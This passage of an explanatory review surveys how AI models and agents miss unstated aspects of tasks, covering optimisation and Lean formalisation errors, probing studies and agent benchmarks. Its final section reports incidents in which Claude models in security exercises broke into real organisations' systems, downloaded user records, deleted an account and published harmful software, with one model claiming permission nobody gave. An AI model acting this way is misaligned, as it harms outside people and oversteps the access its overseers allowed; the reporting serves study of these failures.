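or 0 if that was negative. No model averaged more than 0.77 on any version, although the test included strong models of early 2026 such as Claude Opus 4.6.

A low average can come from programs that crash or from programs that run but find the wrong optimum, and only the second kind could involve a dropped aspect. The score also penalises such omissions only lightly. Without the limit on drivers, the school-trip program has an optimum of £1,200 instead of £1,450, so it would score 1 − 250 ÷ 1,450, or 0.83. That is higher than the best average in the study, even though the plan would leave three minibuses without drivers.

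A second score compares the number of variables, constraints and other components with the reference program, regardless of what they mean. Replacing the limit on drivers with a pointless constraint would not lower this score. Liu and colleagues report that programs often scored well on this measure but did not work when run. Models particularly struggled to match the names in their programs to the values in the tables. This suggests that much of the difficulty was in handling data, which matters in practice but is weak evidence about whether the models understood the situation.

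### The extreme value theorem on an empty interval

Mathematicians also translate statements into formal languages so that a computer can check proofs. The language most widely used in current AI work is Lean, a programming language whose checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. But the checker only tests whether the proof proves the formal statement, so it can't detect when that statement differs from what the mathematician meant.

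The extreme value theorem is a simple example. Textbooks state that a continuous function on a closed interval [*a*, *b*] has a maximum there. A direct translation would be:

For all real numbers *a* and *b*, and every function *f* that is continuous on [*a*, *b*], there is a *c* in [*a*, *b*] such that *f*(*x*) ≤ *f*(*c*) for every *x* in [*a*, *b*].

In Lean, [*a*, *b*] means the set of all *x* with *a* ≤ *x* ≤ *b*, so the interval is empty if *a* is 1 and *b* is 0. Every function counts as continuous on an empty set, but the set contains no *c* at which a maximum could occur, so the translated statement is false. Adding the condition *a* ≤ *b* rules out empty intervals and makes the statement true. Textbooks can leave the condition out because readers assume it.

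Someone would soon notice this omission, because nobody can prove a false statement. Other errors make a statement too easy to prove. Contributors to a public collection of Lean statements once defined a polynomial with odd coefficients as one in which every coefficient is odd. In Lean, a polynomial also has coefficients for powers above its degree, and these are all 0, which is even. No polynomial met the definition, so any claim about all such polynomials would have been vacuously true.

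Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, define a translation as faithful if it is provably equivalent to nearly all the formal statements that competent mathematicians would accept as expressing the original. This definition allows for differences in notation and is reasonable for open conjectures, but it is far too weak for theorems. Any two provable statements trivially imply each other, so "1 + 1 = 2" would count as a faithful translation of the extreme value theorem.

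In practice, Mohammad and Sheikh give the automatic prover only 30 seconds to prove each implication, which will often prevent unrelated theorems from being judged equivalent but makes the verdict depend partly on how strong the prover is. They also examined 400 outputs of a translation system and found that four kinds of error accounted for 94 per cent of the unfaithful ones. These include dropping a condition and changing the order of the quantifiers "for every" and "there is". For instance, "every pupil has a seat" would become "there is a seat that every pupil has".

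### The 291 corrected statements

*Formal Conjectures* (2026) provides the most detailed record of such errors. It describes the collection, hosted by Google DeepMind, that contained the faulty definition of odd coefficients. The collection holds 7,559 statements, including 1,642 open research problems. Contributors have corrected 291 misformalisations, which the paper sorts into three levels. At the translation level, the source is accurate and explicit, and the formaliser introduces the error. At the underspecified level, the source is accurate but leaves something out. At the source level, the text does not express what its author intended.

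| Level | Type | What goes wrong | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Misrepresentation | The formaliser omits a condition or uses the wrong quantifier or connective | 140 | 48.1% |
| Translation | Semantic | The formaliser overlooks how Lean defines an object or operation | 103 | 35.4% |
| Translation | Syntactic | Lean groups the symbols differently from what the formaliser expected | 9 | 3.1% |
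| Underspecified | Implicit convention | The source relies on a condition that experts take for granted | 23 | 7.9% |
| Source | Reporting | The statement changed as later texts repeated it | 15 | 5.2% |
| Source | Mathematical | The source contains a genuine error | 1 | 0.3% |

Semantic errors often come from Lean's conventions about numbers. Its natural numbers have no negatives, so 3 − 5 is 0. Division of natural numbers rounds down, so 1 ÷ 2 × 2 is 0, although it equals 1 with fractions. Someone who fully understands a problem can still make these errors.

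Mathematical problems can leave conventions unstated, just as a question about going to a car wash can leave unstated that the car has to be there. One problem on a list by the mathematician Ben Green concerns two sets of whole numbers between 1 and *N*, each with at least *N*^0.49 members. It asks whether at least one sum of a member from each set must be composite, meaning a product of smaller whole numbers. If *N* is 1, both sets contain only 1, and the only sum is 2, which is prime, so the literal answer is no. Green was asking about large *N*, as any expert would assume, but the first formal version covered every *N* from 1 upwards. Contributors later corrected it.

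Only 8 per cent of the corrections were of this type, whereas unstated requirements were prominent among the errors in everyday decisions. The two results are hard to compare, partly because the number of such errors depends on how many sources leave something unstated. The corrections also cover errors by both people and machines, since people wrote the early statements by hand and most recent contributors use AI tools. Finally, the shares include only the errors that somebody found. Contributors run automatic provers on the collection, which readily expose statements that are trivially true or false but may miss a subtle change of meaning.

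An audit of 100 statements from an early version, none of them open problems, gives a better idea of how many errors get past review. It found at least 14 unfaithful statements. Seven had small changes of meaning that left them at least as hard to prove, four were impossible to prove as written, and three made a weaker claim than the original. The weaker claims are the most dangerous, because a valid proof of one would appear to settle more than it does.

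### Erdős problems 124 and 728

Many of the statements come from a website that catalogues problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Two of these statements show why it matters where a defect arose.

The first formal version of problem 124 contained an unintended extra condition. This translation error weakened the claim, because a proof only had to cover the cases that met the condition. The mathematician Boris Alexeev used the AI prover Aristotle to prove the statement. The proof happened not to use the extra condition, so it also established the claim without it. Lean would still have accepted the proof if it had relied on the condition.

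In problem 728, the defect was in the source. Its formal version asked whether, for all positive numbers *ε* and *C*, there are whole numbers *a*, *b* and *n* such that *a* and *b* are both greater than *εn*, *a*! × *b*! divides *n*! × (*a* + *b* − *n*)!, and

*a* + *b* > *n* + *C* log *n*.

Here *n*! is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to *n*. When *ε* is less than 1, setting *a* and *b* equal to *n* gives an easy solution. Both products are then *n*! × *n*!, so one divides the other, and *a* + *b*, which is 2*n*, exceeds *n* + *C* log *n* once *n* is large enough. The original text omitted the requirements that *ε* be small and that *a* + *b* exceed *n* by only a modest amount. The corrected version adds the upper limit *a* + *b* < *n* + *C*′ log *n*, where *C*′ is any number greater than *C*. This excludes the easy solution for all large *n*.

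An exact translation of the text of problem 728 would state the wrong problem. Comparing the formal statement with the text can reveal the extra condition in problem 124, but it can't reveal the defect in problem 728, because there the two agree. To find that defect, a reader has to know what would make the question interesting or notice that the solution is suspiciously easy.

*Formal Conjectures* reports that when the AI prover AlphaProof proves or disproves statements in the collection, a manual check mostly reveals misformalisations. A solver that searches widely for any valid proof tends to find statements that an error has made easy to prove. The maintainers therefore check whether every claimed solution of an open problem answers the intended question.

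It also helps if other people write the formal statement before anyone has a solution, because the solver then cannot adjust it to fit the proof, although the statement can still be wrong. The collection already contained the Jacobian conjecture when Levent Alpöge found a counterexample with an AI model in 2026, and a formal proof using that existing statement confirmed the result. OpenAI also used the collection's statement, with only technical changes, for its proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow.

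### Did the model misread the problem or encode it wrongly?

A written formalisation shows what is missing, but not always why. Some errors clearly arise in the encoding, such as the semantic and syntactic errors that made up 38.5 per cent of the corrections in *Formal Conjectures*, which concern how Lean works. The causes of the 140 misrepresentations are harder to identify, because a formaliser who leaves out a condition may have failed to notice it, or may have understood it and forgotten to write it down.

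OptArgus allows a similar separation of formulation errors from coding errors, because each output contains both a mathematical formulation and code. If the formulation limits the number of drivers but the code doesn't, the model lost the constraint while programming. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Plus made no errors of this kind in 484 problems each, but they made variable errors in 14.3 and 17.1 per cent of outputs. Nearly all their remaining errors were already in the formulation, so better programming skills alone would not remove them.

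That still does not show that the models misread the problems. A model that read the problem correctly might omit the requirement that the number of buses be whole because many textbook programs allow fractions. An explanation written alongside the program would help distinguish such an omission from a misreading only if it mentioned the requirement.

As with the everyday decisions, a matched pair of problems would test whether the program depends on the requirement. In the second version of the school trip, the hire price would include a driver for every vehicle, so the program should no longer include the limit of five. If a model keeps the limit, the trip would cost £250 more than necessary.

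## Studies of what models represent internally

Researchers examine a model's activations to find out whether it represented a constraint that is missing from its program, because the program alone does not show this. They also want to know whether language models have a situation model at all, since only then could an aspect be missing from it.

People build a situation model as they read. *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (2025) summarises research showing that readers connect each new sentence with the earlier text and with what they know about the world. They immediately notice when a new sentence conflicts with something much earlier in a story, even if it fits the sentence before it. Strohmaier and colleagues hold that language models do none of this.

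### How a probe works

Suppose we want to know whether a model represents planks as pieces that can't be rejoined. We could collect several hundred texts, half of them about things like planks and half about things like water, which can be poured together. At a chosen layer and token, the activations for one text form a list of numbers *h*₁, *h*₂, *h*₃ and so on, often several thousand of them. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds a constant:

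score = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + *w*₃*h*₃ + … + *b*.

Training adjusts the probe's weights and constant, leaving the language model unchanged, until the score is positive for the plank texts and negative for the water texts. We then try the probe on new texts. If it sorts them correctly, the activations contain something that distinguishes the two kinds of text.

Researchers often report a probe's AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen text of the first kind scores higher than one of the second kind. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

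A successful probe does not show that the model uses the information. The probe may have learned to detect something else, such as the word "wood", or to work out the information itself. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) reports that probes recovered the right answer to a sum more than 90 per cent of the time, even when the model's own answer was wrong. But the activations contain the numbers in the sum, so the probes may have learned to calculate the answer. Even if the model did compute the information, its later layers may not use it. To test whether they do, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the model's answer changes.

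A failed probe isn't conclusive either. At first, linear probes failed to find the board position in Othello-GPT, a small model trained on Othello moves, but *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how later ones succeeded.

### Beakers and treasure chests

An influential early study, *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021), probed two language models, BART and T5, for facts that a text implies but does not state. For example, if a player in a text adventure takes the only item out of a chest, the chest is now empty. The study used such adventures and instructions for pouring and draining beakers of coloured liquid.

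The probe of T5 got every fact right for 96.9 per cent of the objects in the adventures and 75.5 per cent of the beakers, but assuming that nothing ever changes already gives 74.1 and 62.7 per cent. The probe recovered the complete situation in only 53.8 per cent of the adventures and 14.3 per cent of the beaker texts. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026) reports that later researchers found most of the accuracy came from trivial cases.

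Li, Nye and Andreas got stronger evidence by editing T5's activations on the beaker texts. They took two texts that began with the same beakers. The first ended with someone draining one beaker, and the second with someone draining another. They copied the activations for the second text's empty beaker into those for the first text. No actual text had produced this combination, in which both beakers were empty. Of the instructions T5 then generated, 75.4 per cent made sense with both beakers empty, compared with 37.9 and 29.1 per cent for the two original texts.

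T5 therefore used the information about the beakers in its activations, at least after extra training on texts of this kind. The experiment left open whether a model's mistakes come from errors in its representation.

### Objects in seven boxes

Readers update their situation model sentence by sentence. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, tested whether language models do the same. Their texts describe the contents of seven boxes, then list changes, such as putting a watch into box 1 or removing a jar from box 2. Each text ends with an unfinished sentence such as "Box 1 contains the".

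They trained two kinds of linear probe on the activations at that final "the", mainly in CodeLlama-13B, which was trained largely on code. One kind predicted which box, if any, an object was in. If the model had kept track of every box, these probes should have worked whichever box the last sentence was about. Their accuracy on objects mentioned in the text stayed below 0.3, where chance is about 0.12. The other kind predicted only whether an object was in the box that the last sentence was about. Their accuracy reached nearly 0.9, where chance is about 0.5.

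CodeLlama-13B thus seems to gather the contents of one box when it reaches a question about that box, without first representing the contents of all seven. It could still represent all seven in a form that linear probes can't read, or spread the information over many tokens. But Tang and colleagues also looked at the activations for each instruction and could not find the updated contents of the affected boxes.

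The researchers then studied how the model handles removal. After "Remove the jar from Box 2", probes could detect that the jar was gone from box 2 both at the word "jar" and at the box number. When the researchers erased this information at the box number, the model still left the jar out of its answer. When they erased it at the word "jar" in the earlier layers, the model included the jar in its answer. The answer therefore did not depend on the information at the box number, even though probes could detect it there.

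This means the model suppresses the jar everywhere and ignores which box it came from. Ignoring the box does no harm on the original test, because each object is in only one box. The shortcut should fail when the box matters, so Tang and colleagues wrote three kinds of text to check this. The table shows how often each model wrongly left the object out.

| Text | Correct answer | CodeLlama-13B | Llama 3.1 70B |
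|---|---|---|---|
| The hat is in box 3, and an instruction removes "the hat" from box 0 | Box 3 still has the hat | 84% | 49% |
| Boxes 0 and 3 each have a pill, and an instruction removes the one in box 0 | Box 3 still has a pill | 56% | 27% |
| One instruction removes the peach from box 1, and the next puts it in box 0 | Box 0 has the peach | 62% | 1% |

For the first two kinds of text, erasing the removal signal restored the object in 59 to 74 per cent of failures. This is the most complete account so far of how a model drops an aspect, because it identifies the shortcut, predicts when the shortcut will fail and partly repairs it.

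### Natural stories, with people for comparison

Lists of boxes are more like program code than ordinary prose. Drożdż and Heilbron used templates to generate short, readable stories in which characters carry objects from place to place, then asked where one object ended up. They tested 48 people as well as language models, and excluded anyone who got fewer than half the answers right on a task.

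People's accuracy at recalling an object's location fell from 87.2 per cent with one object in one place to 65.0 per cent with three objects moving among three places. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B stayed close to 100 per cent throughout. Even the much smaller Pythia-410M reached human-level accuracy when it was scored by comparing the probabilities it assigned to a right and a wrong location. Replacing the objects' names with made-up words made little difference, so the models were not just guessing where such objects usually belong.

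The comparison with people is uneven because people had 40 seconds to read each story and 15 seconds to answer, whereas a language model can refer back to every word of the text. Drożdż and Heilbron also did not probe activations, so near-perfect answers could equally come from a language model that keeps a full situation model or from one that searches the text when the question arrives, as CodeLlama seems to.

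### Which quantities a problem needs

Solving a word problem also requires working out which quantities matter. In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a small model from scratch on artificial school problems about, for example, the number of backpacks in each classroom. After the model had read the question but before it had written anything, probes identified which quantities the solution needed with 95 to almost 100 per cent accuracy.

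The probes also helped explain why, on unfamiliar questions, the model sometimes calculated quantities it didn't need. The probe had already marked the quantity as necessary in half to five sixths of these cases, depending on the test. Those errors were in the model's internal plan and did not arise by chance as it wrote out the solution.

Ye and colleagues also report that the model works out how all the quantities depend on one another before it sees the question. This seems to conflict with the findings about boxes, but when probing the model, they added the names of two quantities to the end of the text before reading the activations. The model may have worked out how those two were related only when their names appeared.

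The problems also leave out common sense, which matters most for dropped aspects. Ye and colleagues deliberately avoided relying on knowledge such as the fact that a burning candle gets shorter. Every relation the solver needs is in the text or in a fixed set of categories.

A model solving a real problem has to select which details to keep. Li, Cao and Cheung (2024), in *Do LLMs Build World Representations?*, found that further training on a planning task strengthened models' tendency to represent what the goal required at the expense of the full state of the world. This is usually efficient, but if a model is wrong about what the goal requires, its representation could leave out something essential.

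### Signs of a missing premise

Other researchers have probed models as they attempt unsolvable problems. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave five reasoning models problems with defects such as a deleted number. They instructed the models to reply "I don't know" if information was missing, so no convention required the models to give a number. Even so, the weakest model declined only 16.9 per cent of the defective problems, and the best, Qwen3-14B, declined 54.2 per cent.

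By the end of the reasoning, probes could usually distinguish defective problems from sound ones with more than 80 per cent accuracy. But the probes used activations from the entire reasoning process, and reasoning models often express doubts in their output, so the probes may partly have detected doubts already visible in the text. A simpler test also suggests that the models could recognise defective problems. Some responses repeated the same reasoning until they reached the length limit. When Liu and colleagues interrupted these responses and asked for an immediate answer, the models correctly replied "I don't know" in more than half of the cases.

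Xiros and colleagues trained separate probes for whether a problem was unsolvable and whether the model's response would treat it as unsolvable. Across seven models, the first kind of probe had AUCs of 0.66 to 0.87 and the second had AUCs of 0.83 to 0.94. One problem asked for the number of licence plates with two different letters, then added that the two letters must be the same. The first probe classified the problem as unsolvable, and the second correctly predicted that the model, Llama 3.1 8B, would treat it as solvable and count the plates.

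To test whether these signals affect answers, Xiros and colleagues pushed the activations in the directions that the probes had found. This made two Qwen3 models decline more unsolvable problems. It also made the smaller one reject up to 60 to 80 per cent of solvable problems, unless the researchers applied the push only where the first probe already indicated a defect. In Llama and Gemma, the push changed the probes' readings but had no effect on the answers. Since nobody has shown that the signal influences what Llama writes, the licence-plate example is not enough to conclude that Llama recognised the contradiction and ignored it.

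### Information that does not reach the answer

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, traced where such information gets lost. They asked models whether a conclusion followed from a list of premises. Half of the 1,200 conclusions followed, and the other half each contained one change that made them invalid. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, answered "yes" every time, but a probe of its activations distinguished valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.96.

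Most of this information was also in the probabilities of the two possible answers, which researchers can read without a probe. The score

*m* = log *p*(yes) − log *p*(no)

was usually higher for valid conclusions, with an AUC of 0.89. But it was above zero for all 1,200, so the model always chose "yes". Requiring a score of about 2.9 instead of zero raised accuracy from 50 to 81 per cent. Showing the model four worked examples had almost the same effect, mainly by shifting the scores until they were centred on zero.

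Villuri and colleagues distinguish three explanations for uninformative answers. If a probe succeeds but the answer probabilities are uninformative, the output doesn't reflect what the model has computed. If the probabilities rank the cases well but all fall on one side of the threshold, the output is miscalibrated. If neither the probe nor the probabilities are very informative, there may be nothing to recover. Qwen3-0.6B was mostly miscalibrated on the logic task. When it had to work out where an ant would be after four to six moves on a grid, it again always answered "yes", but the AUC was only 0.58 for the probe and 0.54 for the probabilities.

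The distinction is also useful for everyday decisions. In *The Model Says Walk*, the need to bring the car lowered most models' preference for walking without reversing it, which resembles miscalibration more than a missing representation. The probe results on the logic task need some caution, because a probe reached an AUC of 0.82 even when the model saw the conclusion without the premises. Part of the signal was therefore how plausible the conclusion sounded. For conclusions that swapped who did what to whom, the AUC was 0.59 without the premises and 0.92 with the full problem, so in those cases, at least, the model had related the conclusion to the premises.

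Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, studied requests that are closer to real tasks. They probed four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters for what a user's request requires: outside information, some processing of that information, or an action that changes something in the world. Paying the largest of this month's utility bills requires all three. The probes got all three right for 92.5 to 94.8 per cent of 920 requests. When asked to classify the requests themselves, the same models were right for only 54 to 69 per cent.

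This gap does not show that the models represent what a request requires but fail to report it. The probes learned from 1,600 labelled requests, while the models had four examples and a description of the categories. Some labelling rules are also arbitrary. For example, "Find a hotel" counts as asking for information even if the user obviously means to book a room. Simple classifiers using only the words of the request, without any model's activations, also got 83 to 86 per cent right.

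A set of misleading requests provides better evidence that the probes detected more than wording. One request quotes a report called "Current Stock" and asks for a number that the request already contains, so nothing needs to be looked up. On this set, the probes' accuracy fell to between 58 and 62 per cent, but the word-based classifiers were right only 36 to 39 per cent of the time. Choo and colleagues did not test whether the models use the information the probes detected when they choose or operate tools.

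### Which causes of error the studies support

There is good evidence that a model can represent an aspect of a task and still give an answer that does not reflect it. CodeLlama's activations show which box an object has left, but its answer depends on a cruder signal. Qwen3-0.6B internally distinguishes valid from invalid conclusions, but a constant bias towards "yes" outweighs the difference. In both cases, the answers improved when researchers intervened, which is stronger evidence than a probe alone.

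Representations can also be wrong or missing, as they were for the unneeded quantities in Ye and colleagues' problems and for the longer ant paths. A wrong answer alone doesn't show whether this has happened, because a model may give the same answer to everything, as Qwen3-0.6B did when it answered "yes" throughout both of Villuri and colleagues' tasks.

It is harder to tell whether a model is following a convention, because a lean towards giving a number might be how such a convention appears in the activations. The prompt in Liu and colleagues' test explicitly allowed the models to decline, so a convention is a less likely explanation there. Villuri and colleagues also found the lean towards "yes" in the version of Qwen3-0.6B that had not yet been trained to answer users, so this training cannot have created the lean.

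None of these studies tests whether models understand a situation but encode it wrongly. Testing this would require, for example, probing a model while it writes an optimisation program. The studies also don't test whether a model would obtain a missing fact if it could ask for it.

Most of the models had between 0.6 and 31 billion parameters, and the largest one probed had 70 billion. None was among the strongest commercial models of 2026. The texts were mostly artificial, and the information was either in the text or visibly missing. No study probed for an unstated fact, such as the length of rope that knots use up, so the finding that models can represent an aspect and fail to use it may not extend to the rope problem.

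### Do models bypass situation models?

These results contradict Strohmaier and colleagues' argument that a program generating one token at a time never builds a situation model. T5 generates text in this way, and changing its internal record of a beaker changed what it wrote next. But CodeLlama did not build up a complete picture as it read, which is consistent with their view. The evidence fits an intermediate view, that a model represents parts of a situation and assembles them when the text requires them. People may read similarly, since Drożdż and Heilbron cite evidence that human readers often settle for a shallow understanding that is good enough.

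If larger models also work this way, the wording of a question could determine which aspects they represent. A question about how many 1.5 m pieces of rope span 12 m mentions the two lengths but not the knots, so a model might not represent the knots. The same model could still answer correctly if asked whether knots use up rope.

Researchers could test this with existing methods by training a probe on other texts to detect whether joining things uses up some of their length, then applying it while a model solves the rope problem. If the probe finds nothing until somebody mentions knots, the model probably hadn't represented them. If the probe detects the loss but the model still answers "eight", researchers could strengthen that signal and see whether the answer rises to nine or more. The same change should leave the answer at eight in a matching problem where the pieces only lie end to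 end.

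## Agent tests and recorded incidents

A language model that only answers questions has only the text it receives and what it learned in training. An agent, a model that acts through tools over several steps, can also look for missing information. Suppose a user asks an agent to order enough 1.5 m pieces of rope to span 12 m. The agent can look up how much rope a knot uses, or ask how the user will join the pieces. But if it overlooks the knots, it will order too little rope before anyone can object.

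An agent sometimes discovers a mistake by acting, for example when a shop's system rejects its order, but the system may also report success despite the mistake. Agent tests differ in what the agent can find out, whether it can ask questions, and whether anyone corrects it.

### Sharing a pair of earphones

*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested 16 models on 205 requests to an agent that controls a phone. Claude Opus 4.5 simulated the phone from a written specification of its apps, settings and rules. The agent could inspect and change the settings but could not ask the user anything.

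In one scenario, the user wants to listen to a podcast with a colleague, each using one of her wireless earphones. Stereo sends different sound to each ear, and the phone's balance is set heavily to the right. To pass, the agent must connect the earphones, switch to mono, centre the balance and leave the podcast playing. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter print a run in which the agent read the audio settings, found both problems and fixed them.

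Most runs went less well. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met every criterion in 48.3 per cent of the scenarios, although on average it met 72.7 per cent of the criteria in each. Llama 4 Scout passed 11.2 per cent. These figures do not measure how often agents fail on ordinary requests, because Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept a scenario only if at least one leading model failed it and at least one passed. Both work for Labelbox, which sells data to AI developers and so has an interest in finding gaps in what models can do. The scenarios also have no matching versions without the requirement, so an agent that switched every phone to mono would appear to have noticed the need for it.

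Sirdeshmukh and Wetter examined 156 runs in which the agent met only some of the criteria but could have discovered the rest. Some agents acted without looking for relevant information, such as a calendar conflict. Others turned on the main feature but missed a setting it depended on, or changed a setting without checking whether the change should be temporary. An agent that never opens the audio settings is missing information, but this may be because it didn't picture the situation. Picturing two people with one earphone each would give it a reason to check the sound.

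The results partly agree with those of the simpler tests of everyday decisions. GPT-5 passed 44.9 per cent of the phone scenarios, more than its successors GPT-5.1 (20.5) and GPT-5.2 (33.7), and it had also beaten both on Wunderlich's car-wash question. But DeepSeek-R1, which had the second-best balanced accuracy on CORE-100, passed only 22.4 per cent.

### One laptop too many

On the phone, an agent could find the relevant settings before it acted. *World of Workflows* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied a harder case, where an action has side effects that the agent cannot see. The researchers, from the company Skyfall AI, used a practice version of ServiceNow, software that businesses use to manage equipment, user accounts and support requests. The practice version contains 55 workflows, automatic procedures that respond to changes in the database, and the agents did not know the workflows'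 rules.

One of their examples shows how a reasonable plan can fail. An agent has to assign two assets, D and E, to a user, and nobody may hold an asset above their security clearance. Suppose the user already has three laptops, and the user, D and E are all at level 3, so both assignments look allowed.

The agent assigns D, and the system reports success. The user now has more than three assets, so one workflow lowers the user's clearance to level 2. That change triggers a second workflow, which removes any asset above the new level, including D. The agent then assigns E, a level 3 asset, to somebody with level 2 clearance. It has received only success messages, so it reports that the job is done.

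The agent treats the clearance as fixed and leaves out that one assignment can change the clearance the next one depends on. As with the Millennium Footbridge, the omission is harmless below a threshold. If the user had started with one laptop, the same plan would have worked.

A new employee who did not know about the workflows would probably make the same mistake, so the first error is weak evidence about the agent's understanding. But the agent could have checked the user's record after assigning D.

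Gupta and colleagues ran 50 tasks twice to find out how much the missing information mattered. Agents saw only the system's ordinary replies in one condition and also saw a log of every change to the database in the other.

| Model | Completed, ordinary replies | Completed without breaking a constraint, ordinary replies | Completed, with log | Completed without breaking a constraint, with log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
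| GPT-5.1 | 22% | 2% | 32% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 6% | 42% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32% | 4% | 58% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26% | 8% | 36% | 14% |

With 50 tasks, 2 per cent is one task, so small differences between models mean little. The log helped all four models, which shows that missing information caused some of the failures. Even with the log, Sonnet 4.5 broke a constraint in 14 of the 29 tasks it completed. The log records changes but not the rules behind them, so an agent may not discover a rule until it has broken it.

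Gupta and colleagues also asked models to predict what an action would change, and the models got fewer than 30 per cent right. They conclude that agents lack a working model of the system, but they also attribute 73.5 per cent of errors to confusion between readable names and the database's internal identifiers. As with the optimisation programs, such errors are weak evidence about dropped aspects.

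### Missing goals, facts and limits

Users also leave out information themselves. *AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares the effects of different omissions on 48 computer tasks, such as setting a directory's permissions or writing a sales report. Each task has one complete version and six underspecified ones, in which the goal, context or constraints are either ambiguous or missing. For instance, a request might omit what to do with a named file, which data source is authoritative, or a ban on opening certain protected information.

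The study tested five models in each of four harnesses, the programs that manage a model's context and tool use. Each model attempted every version three times in each harness, for a total of 20,160 runs. A run succeeded if the agent finished the task and kept to the constraints of the complete version.

| Version of the task | Finished | Kept to the constraints | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
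| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

When the goal or context was missing, most runs ended with the work visibly unfinished. When the constraints were missing, agents finished as often as before, so a user who checked only the result would have no reason to suspect a problem.

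The zero in the last row is partly a product of the scoring, because the evaluators enforced a constraint that the agents were never told about. A careful assistant might avoid some of the forbidden actions anyway, such as opening stored credentials that the task doesn't require, but it could not guess every rule. The score does not distinguish violations that care could have prevented from those the agent could not have foreseen. The ambiguous versions are a fairer test because they mentioned a restriction and left only its scope unclear. Agents kept to the constraints in fewer than half of those runs.

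The agents could ask for clarification but seldom did. They asked in 8.5 to 10.7 per cent of underspecified runs in three of the harnesses, and in 26.6 per cent in the fourth, NullClaw. Nobody answered, so an agent that asked and waited usually failed. Huang and colleagues corrected for this by scoring every run that contained a question as the same system's average result on the complete task. Estimated success rose from 12.5 to 36.6 per cent where the goal was missing, but only from 0 to 3.2 per cent where constraints were missing. Complete tasks succeeded 76.5 per cent of the time, so the 3.2-point rise implies that agents asked in only about 4 per cent of the runs with missing constraints.

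A missing goal is as easy to notice as the missing information in the captain's age problem, but nothing in the request shows that a constraint is missing, as with the knots in the rope problem.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded most often on the complete tasks but came fourth and fifth of the five models on the underspecified ones. The models' order did not change when Huang and colleagues gave credit for asking questions. At least among these five models, success on the complete tasks was a poor predictor of success on the underspecified ones.

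### When the user fills the gaps

In ordinary work, a user who sees a poor draft can explain what is wrong. *π-BENCH* (2026) imitates this with 100 tasks for five fictional users, including a pharmacist and a law trainee, all played by GPT-5.4. The tasks contain 524 hidden requirements, such as a file format the user chose in an earlier session. If the agent neither meets a requirement nor asks about it, the simulated user eventually states it.

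The researchers report two scores. Proactivity is the share of hidden requirements that the agent met unprompted or asked about. Completeness is the share of checklist items it had fulfilled by the end. Across nine models, proactivity ranged from 43.1 to 67.0 per cent and completeness from 52.1 to 67.6 per cent.

The two scores can differ widely. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest proactivity, but its completeness of 61.6 per cent was higher than several models that needed less help. In one group of legal tasks, preparing a matter for a colleague to take over, the models averaged 84.1 per cent for completeness and 38.1 per cent for proactivity. They could draft the document but left the user to point out missing materials and other obstacles.

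Corrections can therefore fix work that began from an incomplete understanding of the task, which weakens the connection between misreading a task and failing it. But the simulated user always knows the missing requirement and mentions it, while a real person who asks whether to walk to the car wash may not have thought about needing the car there either. Many of the hidden requirements are also preferences, such as how to name a file, so missing one is inconvenient but doesn't make the answer wrong.

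The agents still missed between a third and a half of the checklist items after the user had supplied any requirement they had overlooked. Most of those failures must have had another cause, such as poor legal or financial judgement.

### Exercises that reached real systems

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during security exercises. Anthropic's longer assessment in September added a fourth incident and revised the account of the first three.

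In each exercise, the model had to find a piece of secret information on a computer in a fictional scenario. The instructions wrongly stated that the model had no internet access. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the connection open. The instructions also did not list the systems the model was allowed to touch. The people who set the task had therefore misdescribed it in every case, but the models differed in how they handled the evidence of this that they then encountered.

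Claude Opus 4.7 failed to find the information on its intended target, a fictional company, and came across a real company with almost the same name. Its written reasoning called the website and its users real, but it assumed that the company was part of the exercise, downloaded user records and deleted an account. Anthropic later replayed the run and asked the model whether it had permission. It answered yes 75 per cent of the time, but when Anthropic then asked who had given permission, it acknowledged every time that nobody had. Without being asked, it raised the question of permission in only 1.5 per cent of replays.

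An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 also overlooked the question of permission. It accidentally made its target unreachable, recognised that the exercise had become impossible and tried to end it. Another configuration error stopped the command from working, and seven further attempts to give up failed. The model eventually entered an outside organisation's machine, which it took to be part of the exercise. It considered that the machine might belong to somebody unconnected with the exercise in only 1 per cent of its reasoning steps.

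An internal research model did check whether its surroundings were real. After its target shut down, it spent about 50,000 tokens testing the internet connection and wrongly concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the whole internet. It then broke into other organisations' systems, which it mistook for targets meant for other competitors. It stopped when it recognised the name of a real company.

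The incident that worries Anthropic most is one in which Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public repository and 15 outside systems installed it. The model had first written that the site seemed like the real internet and that publishing there would be wrong if it was. In the next step, it concluded that everything was probably simulated. The Decoder reports that it took the date, 2026, as a sign of a simulation. This is the clearest case of a model noticing an aspect of its situation and then discounting it.

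### Was the model misled or biased?

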